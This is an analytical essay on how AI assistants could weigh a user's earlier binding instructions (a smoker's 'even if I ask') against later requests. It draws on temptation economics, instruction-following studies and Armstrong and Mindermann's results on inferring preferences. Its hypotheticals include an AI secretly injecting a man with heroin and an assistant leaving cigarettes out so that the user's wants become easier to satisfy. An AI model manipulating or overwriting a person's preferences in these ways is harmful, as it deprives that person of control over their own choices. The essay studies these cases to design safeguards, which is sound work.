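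The words "even if I ask" also matter. If she had told the assistant only not to offer her cigarettes, she could still ask for one and get it, so a cigarette would be on the menu all evening even if nobody mentioned it. One is on the menu anyway, because the shop on the corner sells them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls a commitment device hard if it removes an option, as burning one's boats does, and soft if it only changes the incentives for taking it. The assistant's refusal is a hard commitment inside the house but only a soft one outside, because she can still walk to the shop. Say that the walk makes a cigarette both less good and less tempting, with $u = 3$ and $v = 3$. Her evening is then worth 7, so the refusal recovers 2 of the 5 points.

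The model assumes set betweenness, which means that if she likes one menu at least as much as another, she ranks the two combined somewhere between them. This rules out temptations that add up, as they might in a house with cigarettes, cigars and a vape. It also rules out some cases where she doesn't know in advance what will tempt her. Gul and Pesendorfer admit that both are plausible but set them aside to stay close to standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the assumption excludes too much. Uncertainty seems the more serious omission for the smoker, who can't know on Monday whether Friday's craving will be a 2 or an 8. But it gives her another reason for the instruction, since she would cope with an offer at 2 but not at 8.

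### Last week's smoker and tonight's

Gul and Pesendorfer stress that their diner is one person whose preferences don't change between morning and lunch. In their model, a craving makes her worse off, so she is clearly better off without the hamburger on the menu. An older approach, which they trace to Strotz in 1955, treats the diner at noon as a separate self with different preferences, whom her morning self tries to outmanoeuvre. They point out that under this approach removing an option can never be a clear gain, because the later self loses by it. When temptation always wins, the two models predict the same behaviour, so the assistant can't tell from watching her whether it is helping one person or favouring her earlier self over her later one.

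Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens and survive, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ordered them to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go. An arrangement like this, in which a person takes sides against their later self, is called a Ulysses contract. Some people with recurring mental illness write one to ask in advance for treatment that they expect to refuse. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about such tactics as "self-command".

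The smoker's earlier instruction deserves weight because she foresaw the later request. Ulysses' crew learned nothing from his struggling, because he had told them to expect it. The smoker was also calm when she gave her instruction, and could think about the long term as well as the next few minutes. An assistant that always obeys her latest request is less useful to her because it can't help her quit, which she wants to do. Refusing to let people bind themselves also limits what they can do with their lives.

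On the other hand, tonight's smoker is the one who has to get through the evening, and she knows things she didn't know last week, if only what giving up feels like. The earlier self is not always wiser, since people also make resolutions because of a hangover, a frightening article, or a row with a husband who hates the smell. It is also somewhat paternalistic for a machine to refuse an adult a legal product because of what she said last week. One could reply that she imposed the refusal on herself, but that reply is weaker the more she has changed since.

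At eleven o'clock on the fourth night after her last cigarette, she is irritable and can't sleep, and she tells the assistant to bring her one. She gave her standing instruction with this kind of evening in mind. On Monday she could already have given nearly every reason she has tonight for wanting the cigarette. If she has never tried to quit before, she may not have known how bad withdrawal would be, and that is new information. But it is a poor reason to smoke now, because she has already been through part of the withdrawal and would have to go through it again to quit. Her earlier instruction therefore outweighs tonight's request fairly easily.

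Two years later she asks again, in the same words. She may now have an illness that will kill her within months whatever she does, and want to smoke on the balcony. Or she may be healthy and have decided, after months of thought, that she would rather have the pleasure than the extra years. The illness is a new fact, while the decision reflects a change in what she values. She foresaw neither when she gave the instruction. An assistant that stored her instruction as a constraint would still refuse her, and so would the learner that decided her requests carry no information. Refusing would be wrong in either case, and cruel if she is dying.

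In the middle of withdrawal, she may well say that she has thought it over and mean it, so sincerity doesn't distinguish these evenings. An assistant could even have steered her into saying so. The evenings differ mostly in whether she would say the same after the craving had passed, which the assistant can't observe at eleven o'clock.

The menu numbers give a rough idea of how much doubt the instruction can bear. Let $p$ be the chance that she has really changed her mind, so that smoking would now be worth 10 to her, going without would be worth 4, and nothing tempts her either way. An absolute refusal costs her 6 if she has changed and saves her 5 if she hasn't. Refusing is the better bet when

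$$5(1-p) > 6p$$

which holds while $p$ is below about 45 percent. The sum counts a point lost by the changed smoker as equal to a point lost by the struggling one, and a partisan of either self could dispute that exchange rate. Still, four days after quitting $p$ is presumably small. After two years it may not be, and an instruction with no way out would go on costing her 6 every evening.

### Taking the instruction back

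The smoker therefore needs a way to cancel her instruction that works on the balcony but not at eleven o'clock on the fourth night. Asking for a cigarette can't be enough, and neither can saying "forget what I told you", because she would soon learn to say that first, much as Alice does with her diet in the story by Carroll and colleagues. In the menu model, an instruction she can cancel on the spot leaves the cigarette on tonight's menu, so the evening is worth 5, as if she had never given the instruction.

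The assistant can tell a craving from a real change of mind only by how long it lasts, so a delay helps. Suppose that 90 of every 100 attempts to cancel the instruction come from a craving and 10 from a real change of mind. The assistant waits three days, then asks the smoker whether she still wants to cancel. If one in ten cravings and nine in ten changes of mind last that long, 9 of each remain, and the share of real changes rises from 10 percent to 50. Another three days would raise it to 90 percent on the same assumptions, but that figure is optimistic because a craving that has lasted three days is probably more persistent than most. The delay also makes a smoker who has truly changed her mind go three evenings without a cigarette on the balcony, unless she walks to the shop to buy some.

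A delay is useless when the request can't wait. For a woman in labour, a three-day wait is the same as a refusal, so her instruction needs a rule that someone can apply on the spot. If this is her first child, she can also say more plausibly than the smoker that she has learned something new since giving the instruction.

The smoker could name a witness in advance, someone who has to agree before the instruction lapses. A friend can look at her and ask what has changed, and can often tell whether she is miserable or has thought it over better than an assistant that has only her words. But she then has to explain herself to someone else to get a cigarette, and the witness may have his own wishes. A husband who hates the smell, for example, would be a bad choice. The arrangement also fails if the witness always agrees, since that is no better than having no rule, or if he never does, since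 he has then taken over the authority she meant to keep for her earlier self.

She can also state exceptions when she gives the instruction, such as "never, unless a doctor has told me that I am dying." Nobody then has to judge her state of mind, and her earlier wishes are fully respected because she chose the exceptions herself. But this handles the balcony case only if she anticipated it. A smoker whose values change over a winter will rarely have listed that change in advance, and an exception like "unless I sincerely change my mind" would again require someone to judge her state of mind. She may also argue about what an exception covers. If she allows herself a cigarette at weddings, for example, she may argue that other parties count too.

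For cigarettes, a delay followed by a confirmation looks best, with a witness for the rare case that can't wait. Mistakes in either direction do little harm, because a wrong refusal lasts only a few evenings and one cigarette doesn't end an attempt to quit. The same rule would be too lax where a wrong grant is irreversible, and too strict where a wrong refusal means hours of pain. It is also worth giving the instruction an end, as Ulysses did when he had his crew untie him once the ship was past the island. If the instruction lapses after a year unless the smoker renews it, she can decide whether to renew it when she is calm, which is when she can be expected to do so.

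### What existing systems do with old instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source. In the version of October 27, 2025, the company's own fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, the developer who built the application, the user, and default guidelines. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one supersedes the earlier. Under that rule, the smoker's later request overrides her earlier instruction, even though the instruction included "even if I ask." OpenAI continues to revise the document. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced new principles for users under 18.

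Following the latest instruction is a sensible default for a tool, since most people who contradict themselves have changed their minds about something minor, such as a font or a restaurant. But this default prevents a user from making a Ulysses contract, in which an earlier message overrides a later one. Ranking instructions by source offers a way around this. A smoker who built her own assistant could put "never order cigarettes, even if the user asks" in the developer's instructions, which would outrank her later request as a user. How well this works depends on how easily she can change the developer's settings when she wants a cigarette.

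An instruction may also disappear without anyone cancelling it. OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts remain.

The problem appeared earlier in recommender systems. YouTube lets users press "Don't recommend channel" or "Not interested", and in 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published an audit of these controls. *Does This Button Work?* used data from 22,722 volunteers and a survey of 2,757 participants. Mozilla reported that the most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", prevented only 43 percent of the recommendations that people had tried to stop. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 percent, a dislike 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent. One volunteer removed a video about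 a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week, and the timeline Mozilla published later shows a video about something a dad ate. Mozilla measured only the system's output, so the results don't show whether YouTube treated the channel button as a constraint and the other controls as weak evidence.

With language models, researchers have mostly tested whether a model still follows an earlier instruction after a long conversation. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* with 1,000 pairs of a preference and a question, expressing each preference in three ways. For example, a user might say that she doesn't like jazz and, after some unrelated conversation, ask what to do in New Orleans. Any standard answer would recommend a jazz club. When the user had stated the preference outright, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to below 30 percent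 after five turns of unrelated conversation, and after ten turns most of the models were below 10 percent.

The models could often still follow the preference when reminded to consider what the user had said. On questions about restaurants while travelling, asked ten turns after the user stated the preference, a one-sentence reminder raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7 to 91 percent and that of OpenAI's o1-preview from 50 to 98. After 300 turns, the same reminder kept o1-preview at 98 percent but did not help Gemini. These models date from 2024 and have long since been replaced, so the figures are of historical interest. The test is also easier than the smoker's case, because when Zhao and colleagues gave the user two conflicting preferences, they scored the model on the later one.

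More recent models still drift. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each, with another language model as judge. The rules came from real users and concerned form and style, such as answering in at most 100 words. When the user gave one rule at the start and kept it unchanged, average accuracy fell by 26 percent between the first turn and the last. When the user added further rules along the way, up to three, it fell by 63 percent. Replacing the old rule with a new one brought accuracy back to its starting level. So these models followed new instructions readily and old ones less well, which is roughly the opposite of what the smoker needs.

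Not all models drift. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (October 2026) tests separately whether a model can restate a rule and whether it follows the rule when answering a request the rule covers. Most of the models were stable, and one clearly wasn't. They broke rules about exact form somewhat more often than rules about meaning, which is mildly encouraging for a rule about cigarettes. But the user in these conversations only keeps asking ordinary questions on the same subject, whereas the smoker asks for the rule to be broken.

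## Why behaviour does not show which preference counts

Suppose the assistant knew exactly what the smoker would do in every situation, including what she would say on the fourth night of withdrawal and two years later on the balcony. It still couldn't tell from this whether her instruction or her request expresses what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that complete knowledge of a person's behaviour does not limit what her reward function might be, unless the learner also assumes something about how rational she is.

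### Planners and rewards

Their model divides a person into two parts. Her reward function $R$ gives a number to each action in each situation. Her planner $p$ is the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all her skill along with her biases, cravings and forgetfulness. Her policy $\pi$ is what comes out:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any pair $(p, R)$ that satisfies this equation is compatible with her behaviour. The learner sees only $\pi$ and has to work backwards, like someone who is told that two numbers multiply to 12 and asked for the first. The formula with $\beta$ from the coffee example avoids this difficulty by fixing the planner in advance.

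Even with a fixed planner, some ambiguity remains. Doubling every reward does not change which action is best, and this is harmless. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a less obvious change, which adds any number $\Phi(s)$ to the reward in each state $s$ and subtracts the $\Phi$ expected in the next state, discounted in the same way as later rewards. These terms cancel over time, except the one for the starting state, so the person behaves as before. A learner can resolve such ambiguities by watching a rational person in enough different environments.

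Irrationality creates an ambiguity that observing more behaviour may never remove. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, there is a planner that produces $\pi$ from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$. Without any assumptions about planners, the learner can't even rule out that the smoker wants only to collect stamps and is very bad at it.

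This matters because the assistant acts on its guess. A policy's regret is the difference between the best obtainable reward and the reward the policy obtains. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret. The assistant can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the smoker's behaviour.

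### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Results like this usually have little practical force, because a learner can prefer simple hypotheses. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a straight line, and nobody hesitates to draw the line. One might hope that the stamp-collecting theory would lose in the same way to something more sensible. But some absurd theories of the smoker are very simple once the learner can describe what she does:

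- She wants nothing, and her planner outputs her behaviour anyway.
- In every situation she wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks whatever has the highest immediate reward.
- In every situation she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and her planner picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing. A program for any compatible pair, including the true one, becomes a program for her policy if one adds a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three pairs above. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair, whatever that is. (This holds for reasonable programming languages. In a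 contrived language, the single character "0" could stand for the true pair.)

Another pair reverses what she wants. It puts a minus sign in front of every reward in the true pair and replaces the planner with one that acts on the negative of whatever reward it is given. The two changes cancel, so behaviour stays the same, and the program is barely longer.

An appendix to the paper illustrates the reversal with a game of poker. Alice has a full house and can only lose to a pair of tens in Bob's hand. She calls. She may want the money and have concluded that Bob probably doesn't hold the tens. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a lot, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. In this hand, each reward function is exactly the negative of the other. Most people could tell which one she has by watching her play other hands, but Armstrong and Mindermann point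 out that doing so already requires many assumptions about people.

If Alice were a program, one could read her code and see whether she calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But someone would have to know that a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and a human brain has no labels. Some programs also contain nothing that would show what they prefer. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an online essay, describes an agent whose whole algorithm is to press one button until an outsider presses a third, and then switch to pressing the second. It might like the first button and malfunction when the outsider interferes, or it might like whichever button the outsider has selected.

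Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair also has to specify what counts as a bias, but people disagree about this, and sometimes change their own answers when the question is worded differently. Behaviour alone does not contain any of this information. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which they support with examples but do not prove.

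It is also the weaker part. A similar argument would seem to show that favouring simplicity can't identify the laws of physics, because "the universe began empty, and then exactly these events happened" is a degenerate theory of everything. Physicists don't worry much about that. The laws we want may well be the simplest way to generate the events, and a reasonable account of the smoker might likewise be the simplest way to generate her behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, which can make them much less probable. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so if reversing the signs took twenty bits, the learner would favour the right pair over its reverse by about a million to one.

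This objection shows only that the razor might work. The number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and nobody has a theory of which language is right. More seriously, the simplest program for a person's behaviour may describe neurons without containing a planner or a reward function. Someone would still have to decide which neural processes the assistant should serve and which it should compensate for.

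### The feast and the injection

Much can depend on the choice of pair. For example, an AI system can secretly inject a person with heroin or leave him alone. He will seek more heroin if it injects him and enjoy a huge feast if it doesn't.

There are three candidates for his reward function. The first is pleasure, which gives heroin 1 and the feast 1/3. The second is endorsed enjoyment, meaning enjoyment that people would generally endorse as genuine, which gives heroin 0 and the feast 1/2. The third, the twisted reward, equals pleasure if he has had the injection and endorsed enjoyment if he hasn't. There are also two candidate planners. The rational planner always picks the option with the higher reward. The hijacked planner does the same until he has had an injection, after which it picks heroin whatever the reward function is.

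| Planner | Reward | If injected | If left alone | Fits his behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Pleasure | Heroin | Heroin | No |
| Rational | Endorsed enjoyment | Feast | Feast | No |
| Rational | Twisted | Heroin | Feast | Yes |
| Hijacked | Pleasure | Heroin | Heroin | No |
| Hijacked | Endorsed enjoyment | Heroin | Feast | Yes |
| Hijacked | Twisted | Heroin | Feast | Yes |

Observation has eliminated half of the pairs and can't eliminate any more, because the remaining three imply the same behaviour from him in every situation. But they differ in what they imply the system should do. Under the twisted reward, injecting him leads to heroin, worth 1, and leaving him alone leads to a feast, worth 1/2, so the system should inject him. Under endorsed enjoyment, the heroin is worth 0 and the feast is still worth 1/2, so the system should leave him alone.

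The twisted reward looks contrived, but giving it a low probability may not make it harmless. Suppose the system gives it probability $\varepsilon$ and assigns the remaining probability to endorsed enjoyment. The injection then has an expected value of $\varepsilon$, and the system injects him only if $\varepsilon$ is above 1/2. This threshold depends on putting the pleasure of heroin and the enjoyment of a feast on a common scale. His behaviour does not determine that scale, because he never gets to choose whether to have the injection. If the pleasure values were a hundred times larger, all three pairs would still predict the same behaviour, but the system would inject him whenever $\varepsilon$ was above half a percent. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough prize outweighs any doubt about whether it exists.

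### Overwriting as regret

The pairs also give different accounts of what the injection did to him. According to the hijacked planner with endorsed enjoyment, he still wants what he wanted before, and the drug made him act against it. Armstrong and Mindermann use this idea to define overwriting, which they call overriding the human reward function. Given a compatible pair, a system's action $A$ overwrites a person's preferences to the extent that it leaves him acting badly by his own reward function:

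$$V^*(R \mid A) - V^{\pi}(R \mid A)$$

The first term is the reward he would get after $A$ if he acted as well as possible, and the second is the reward he will actually get. When the reward is endorsed enjoyment, the injected man could still have had the feast, worth 1/2, but he takes heroin, worth 0. The injection therefore has a regret of 1/2, and leaving him alone has a regret of 0.

With the twisted reward, the injection has zero regret, because he wants heroin and gets it. One could also treat him as a born opiate-seeker whose reward is pleasure and whose planner fails without the injection, so he goes to the feast instead. This pair fits his behaviour too, but under it, leaving him alone overwrites his preferences, with a regret of $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$. So regret can measure how far an action overwrites someone's preferences only after a designer has chosen a pair, and can't detect overwriting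 from behaviour alone.

A different test is whether his behaviour after the action would still depend on his reward function. An incompetent person never gets much of what he wants, but he would do different things if he wanted different things. With the hijacked planner, the injected man would seek heroin whatever he wanted. The two tests give different results for the hijacked planner with the twisted reward. The regret is 0, because the drug forces him to do what he would have chosen anyway, but he still counts as overwritten under the dependence test. This seems right, because drugging a man into doing what he wants still takes the choice away from him.

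Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the regret measure is too broad. It has no natural default, so a system that only fails to help also counts as overwriting. Suppose the man, left alone, eats a sandwich worth 1/4 when he could have had the feast worth 1/2. A system that does nothing then has a regret of 1/4. A drug that forced him to eat the feast would have a regret of 0, so it scores better than doing nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination. The dependence test does rule out the feast drug, because a man who has taken it will eat the feast whatever he wants, so it may be worth using both tests.

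The smoker's assistant faces the same problem. If her real reward function gives a low value to smoking, the assistant's regret grows each time it lets her go out to buy cigarettes. It could reduce that regret by locking the door, but she only asked it not to bring her cigarettes, which is a much weaker request than making sure she never smokes.

### Where the meta-preference comes in

At least two pairs fit everything the smoker does. In the first, she likes smoking and plans rationally, and she gave Monday's instruction to please her husband. In the second, she wants to be free of cigarettes, and on Friday the craving takes over her planner. Asking her which is right would not settle the question, because her answer is more behaviour, and each pair can include a planner that predicts it. The same is true if she disowns the craving when she is calm and defends it when she isn't.

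The learner could sensibly decide to believe what she says when she is calm, but it can't learn that rule from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a rule a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the reward function or the planner that observation can't supply. They connect the need for one to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. This is Watson's objection to Frankfurt in mathematical form. Her preference about her craving is one more fact about her, and it helps to identify the right pair only if someone has assumed that it has authority over the craving.

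Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, who also simulate a recommender that serves users worse as it learns how they react, put the point in terms of information. If $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, then

$$H(R, p) > H(\pi)$$

so someone who has learned the policy still has something left to learn about the pair. In the feast example, what remains is mostly the answer to one yes-or-no question: does he really want the heroin once he has had the injection? Gorman and Armstrong name meta-preferences as one source of such answers. Some say how to settle a conflict, such as "moral values are more important than taste-based preferences". Others ask for the removal of unendorsed factors, such as unconscious prejudices.

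Many other normative assumptions are so ordinary that nobody notices them. When a man is red in the face and shouting insults, people assume that he is angry and that this isn't a good thing. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people can agree about what others want only because they share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. Programmers routinely rely on these assumptions. To train a clickbait filter, someone has to label examples of clickbait, which is roughly what people click on but would rather not have seen. The labeller has to judge what readers would rather not have seen, because their clicks don't show it.

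Shared assumptions work less well for the smoker, because her friends might disagree about which of her preferences counts. Her instruction indicates which of their views the assistant should adopt, at least about bringing her cigarettes. Designers can build such statements into a learner in several ways, but in each case they have to specify when a person's statement about their own preferences counts.

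### How far psychology can narrow the choice

A practical researcher might reply that nobody needs to consider every possible planner, because people don't consistently act against their own goals, and psychologists know a good deal about the mistakes they do make. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning that assume people maximise expected reward. These methods get useful results despite the ambiguity. Google Maps inferred what travellers want from 110 million trips, using a 360-million-parameter model, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The assumption of rationality does little harm there, because drivers mostly take routes they are content to have taken, and few of them ask an app to refuse a route they might later request.

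Where people are less rational, researchers try to model the mistakes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses the human ratings that train language models, and lets the rationality parameter $\beta$ vary with the responses a rater is judging. The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns how people turn rewards into behaviour from cases where the reward is already known. This could work well for a task such as stacking boxes, where an experimenter can tell people what to aim for. For addiction, someone would have to label what each addict really wants, which is what the method is meant to infer.

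Measuring how long people take to choose also helps. In a test with 100 agents, *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) compared a model that used only choices with one that also used response times. The second model estimated a higher discount factor, meaning more patience, for almost 90 percent of the agents, so choices alone seem to make people look slightly more impatient than they are. But response times are also behaviour, and inferring preferences from them requires a model of how people decide, which is another assumption about the planner.

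A learner can also intervene instead of just watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds or fails at its own unknown rate. An AI system sees only what she picks. Some users have a fixed bias in how they perceive the results. Suppose one option succeeds 40 percent of the time, and the user sees every success correctly but mistakes half the failures for successes. To her, it succeeds 70 percent of the time ($0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$). If she misperceives every option in this way, she will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the options really succeeded at the rates she perceives. The system can only guess which of the two users it is dealing with, however long it watches.

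Confirmation bias differs from a fixed bias because it depends on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues let the system make an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with confirmation bias who was already confident in it explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. They prove that a long enough run of failures can distinguish the two users with any desired reliability. The test can be useless against a fixed bias, for example when a user overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly. It is still unknown whether watching the user without intervening could ever reveal confirmation bias.

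This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who already give their learner the person's response to every intervention. The test works because Biechy and colleagues consider only two kinds of user and know how each would react. It is also a test for distorted beliefs, and the smoker may have none about cigarettes.

Research on impatience comes closer to her case. Someone with present bias gives extra weight to immediate payoffs, so she plans on Monday to abstain on Friday and then changes her mind when Friday comes. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) estimates this bias from people's choices. It assumes that people are sophisticated, meaning they foresee their bias, and uses circumstances that change later payoffs but not present ones. Even then, more than one description of a person's impatience may fit the choices, depending on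 how many periods or states the data cover.

The smoker seems sophisticated in this sense, since she predicted her own request. With enough data, an economist might estimate how much extra weight she gives to tonight. But calling that weight a bias is a normative assumption, because a reward function in which tonight matters more would fit the same choices. Two smokers could be equally impatient by this measure, but one might see her impatience as a weakness and want an assistant to correct for it, while the other sees it as good sense and wouldn't want the correction.

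## Ways to build meta-preferences into a learned reward function

The smoker's behaviour doesn't determine when her instruction should count, so a designer who wants it to count has to write a rule for that. Armstrong proposed several such rules between 2016 and 2019, and Steiner and others responded with their own ideas. Nearly all of these proposals exist only as online essays with a few formulas and no experiments, so any numbers used for the smoker have to be invented.

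### Strict precedence

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong builds the reward function from a person's revealed preferences and a bias term that corrects them. Only the person's own higher-order preferences can determine the bias term, whereas psychologists usually decide what goes on a list of human biases. Something therefore counts as a bias only if the person endorses calling it one. Higher-level preferences always override lower-level ones.

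Suppose the assistant watches the smoker for a year and infers that an evening cigarette is worth 5 points more to her than going without. Because she has disowned the craving, the assistant moves the 5 points into the bias term and doesn't fetch the cigarette. If another smoker is just as impatient but thinks his impatience is good sense, the assistant leaves his bias term empty and fetches his cigarette.

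The assistant's behavior depends on exactly what she disowned. Perhaps 4 of the cigarette's points come from the craving and 1 from the pleasure of standing on the balcony with a friend. If she disowns only the craving, the cigarette is still worth 1 point, so the assistant fetches it even though she told it never to. A bias term corrects the assistant's estimate of what she wants, but it can't represent an instruction about what the assistant may do.

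How strongly she feels makes no difference either. Even if she is dying and badly wants to smoke on the balcony, her old resolution still takes priority, unless she also holds a third-level preference that it shouldn't bind her now. Armstrong uses the same device to address his own worry about procrastination and imagination.

The learner also has to find out a person's meta-preferences, which she knows only roughly. Armstrong suggests using the ones she would have endorsed during the past year if someone had asked, since the learner can't influence the past. But the learner can still choose the questions, and "Do you want a craving to rule you?" would probably lead to a different value for the bias term than "Do you want to give up one of your few pleasures?"

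A harder case for this rule is someone with anorexia, who may regard her hunger as a weakness and tell the assistant never to bring her food, even if she asks. Her instruction has the same form as the smoker's, so under strict precedence the assistant treats her hunger as a bias and obeys. Armstrong advises designers to be conservative and stay close to the meta-preferences that people feel most strongly about, but this doesn't help her because her wish to ignore her hunger is probably her strongest meta-preference.

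Even an accurate bias term could be used to exploit people. For example, a tobacco company could take advantage of knowing that a smoker gives in to cravings at eleven at night. Summarizing his work with Gorman in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, Armstrong (2022) argues that AI systems at every level of power and alignment should learn people's preferences, labelled as such, rather than their biases.

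### Preference divergence points

Strict precedence applies the smoker's meta-preferences to everything she does. In 2017, Armstrong singled out the moments when they matter most, when the system's own action determines what the person will later want.

If an assistant hands a man one of his shoes, he looks for the other. Which shoe he looks for depends on the assistant, but he wants a matching pair either way. Now suppose the assistant can make him fall in love with either a woman in Lisbon or a woman in Oslo, and he will move to wherever she lives. Here it is more natural to say that he has two possible reward functions and the assistant picks one.

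Write $A$ for the assistant's act, $R_A$ for the reward function the person has if the assistant does it, and $R_{\neg A}$ for the one he has if it doesn't. Let $I_A$ be 1 if it does $A$ and 0 otherwise. One can always glue the two together:

$$R(\mu) = I_A R_A + \mu\,(1 - I_A)\,R_{\neg A}$$

Every positive value of $\mu$ predicts the same behaviour from him, because he lives on only one branch and rescaling its rewards doesn't change what he does. But the assistant has to compare the branches, so it needs to know $\mu$. The unknown scale in the story of the heroin and the feast was a $\mu$ of this kind.

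Suppose the smoker has been off cigarettes for a month, and the assistant could start leaving a packet on the kitchen table. If it does, she relapses and smokes contentedly, and she scores 10 because her main want is now easy to satisfy. If it doesn't, she takes up running and wants to complete a marathon, which is hard, so she scores 6. With $\mu = 1$, the assistant puts out the packet. It leaves her alone only if $6\mu > 10$, or $\mu$ is above about 1.67. Armstrong calls this unsafe, especially where one of the two reward functions is much easier to satisfy than the other.

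He therefore wants the system to use the person's meta-preferences to set $\mu$ at such a point. The smoker's instruction suggests that she would rather become the runner, so $\mu$ should be above 1.67. The instruction doesn't determine how far above, but the assistant doesn't need to know that for this decision.

Armstrong leaves open how different the two reward functions must be before the system has to ask. The smoker and the runner would both want to sleep well and see their friends, and he suggests that the remaining difference matters to the extent that she would give up these shared wants for it. Almost anything an assistant does changes someone's tastes a little, so a low threshold would make it ask constantly, while a high one would let a gradual change through.

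The weight $\mu$ can also depend on what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant had the option in January of showing her a documentary about lung disease. If it did, her meta-preferences now set $\mu$ at 3, and if it didn't, they set it at 1. The assistant would then be consulting an opinion it had produced. Armstrong treats January as a divergence point one level up, and would settle it by asking whether she wants frightening films to form her views about smoking. The assistant could have influenced her answer to that question too.

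This rule may not apply on the fourth night of withdrawal. If one cigarette wouldn't change what she goes on to want, there is no divergence, and the assistant needs another way to weigh her request against her instruction. The rule is better at preventing the assistant from overwriting her preferences than at resolving conflicts between preferences she already has.

### Weighted synthesis

By 2019 Armstrong had replaced strict precedence with a scheme in which every preference has a weight and a meta-preference can be outweighed. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, which sets out an earlier version, aims for an adequate answer instead of an elegant one because elegant theories of what people want tend to ignore most of what they want. An adequate answer must avoid anything disastrous by the person's current values, and each of her strong values must strongly influence the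 result unless her other values strongly conflict with it.

The 2019 scheme starts from partial preferences, each of which compares two situations in a person's head while holding everything else fixed. One example is "I don't want to go down that alley, lest I get mugged." Armstrong acknowledges that counting these as the person's preferences is a normative assumption. Because they come from the person's mental models, they give the learner the kind of information that he and Mindermann proved behaviour lacks. The system finds them by asking short hypothetical questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. Starting from the top level, it then uses each meta-preference to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below it, and adds up the results.

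The earlier version gives the arithmetic. A value $v$ starts with a weight $w(v)$ between 0 and 100. Other values can endorse it or disown it, with a strength $\theta$ between 1 and −1. If an endorsement counts in proportion to the weight of the value behind it, the adjusted weight is

$$w'(v) = \max\Big(0,\; w(v) + \sum_{u} w'(u)\,\theta(u, v)\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the values $u$ that the system has already dealt with. Give the smoker's craving a weight of 60 and her plain wish to go without a weight of 40. On these numbers alone, she gets the cigarette. Now add an objection to the craving, with a weight of 50 and a $\theta$ of −1. If the system deals with the objection first, the craving drops to 10 and she goes without.

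Values can also endorse each other in a circle, and then no order is the right one. *Resolving human values* gets round this by averaging over every possible order. In half of them the craving comes before the objection and keeps its full 60, so the average is 35. The 2019 scheme sorts values into levels and takes the higher levels first. Here is the weight that the craving keeps under each rule, to set against 40 for going without:

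| Weight of her objection | Strict precedence | Higher levels first | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 45 |
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Averaging never removes more than half of the craving. If her wish to go without had a weight of only 25, even the strongest objection would not stop the assistant from fetching the cigarette.

None of the rules makes the craving count negatively. *Resolving human values* separates wanting to be thin, wanting to be fat and not wanting to care about one's weight. Not wanting to care can cancel the desire to be thin, but it isn't a desire to be fat. Similarly, the smoker's objection to her craving can remove the assistant's reason to fetch cigarettes without giving it a reason to keep them from her, for example by locking the front door. This is roughly what she asked for.

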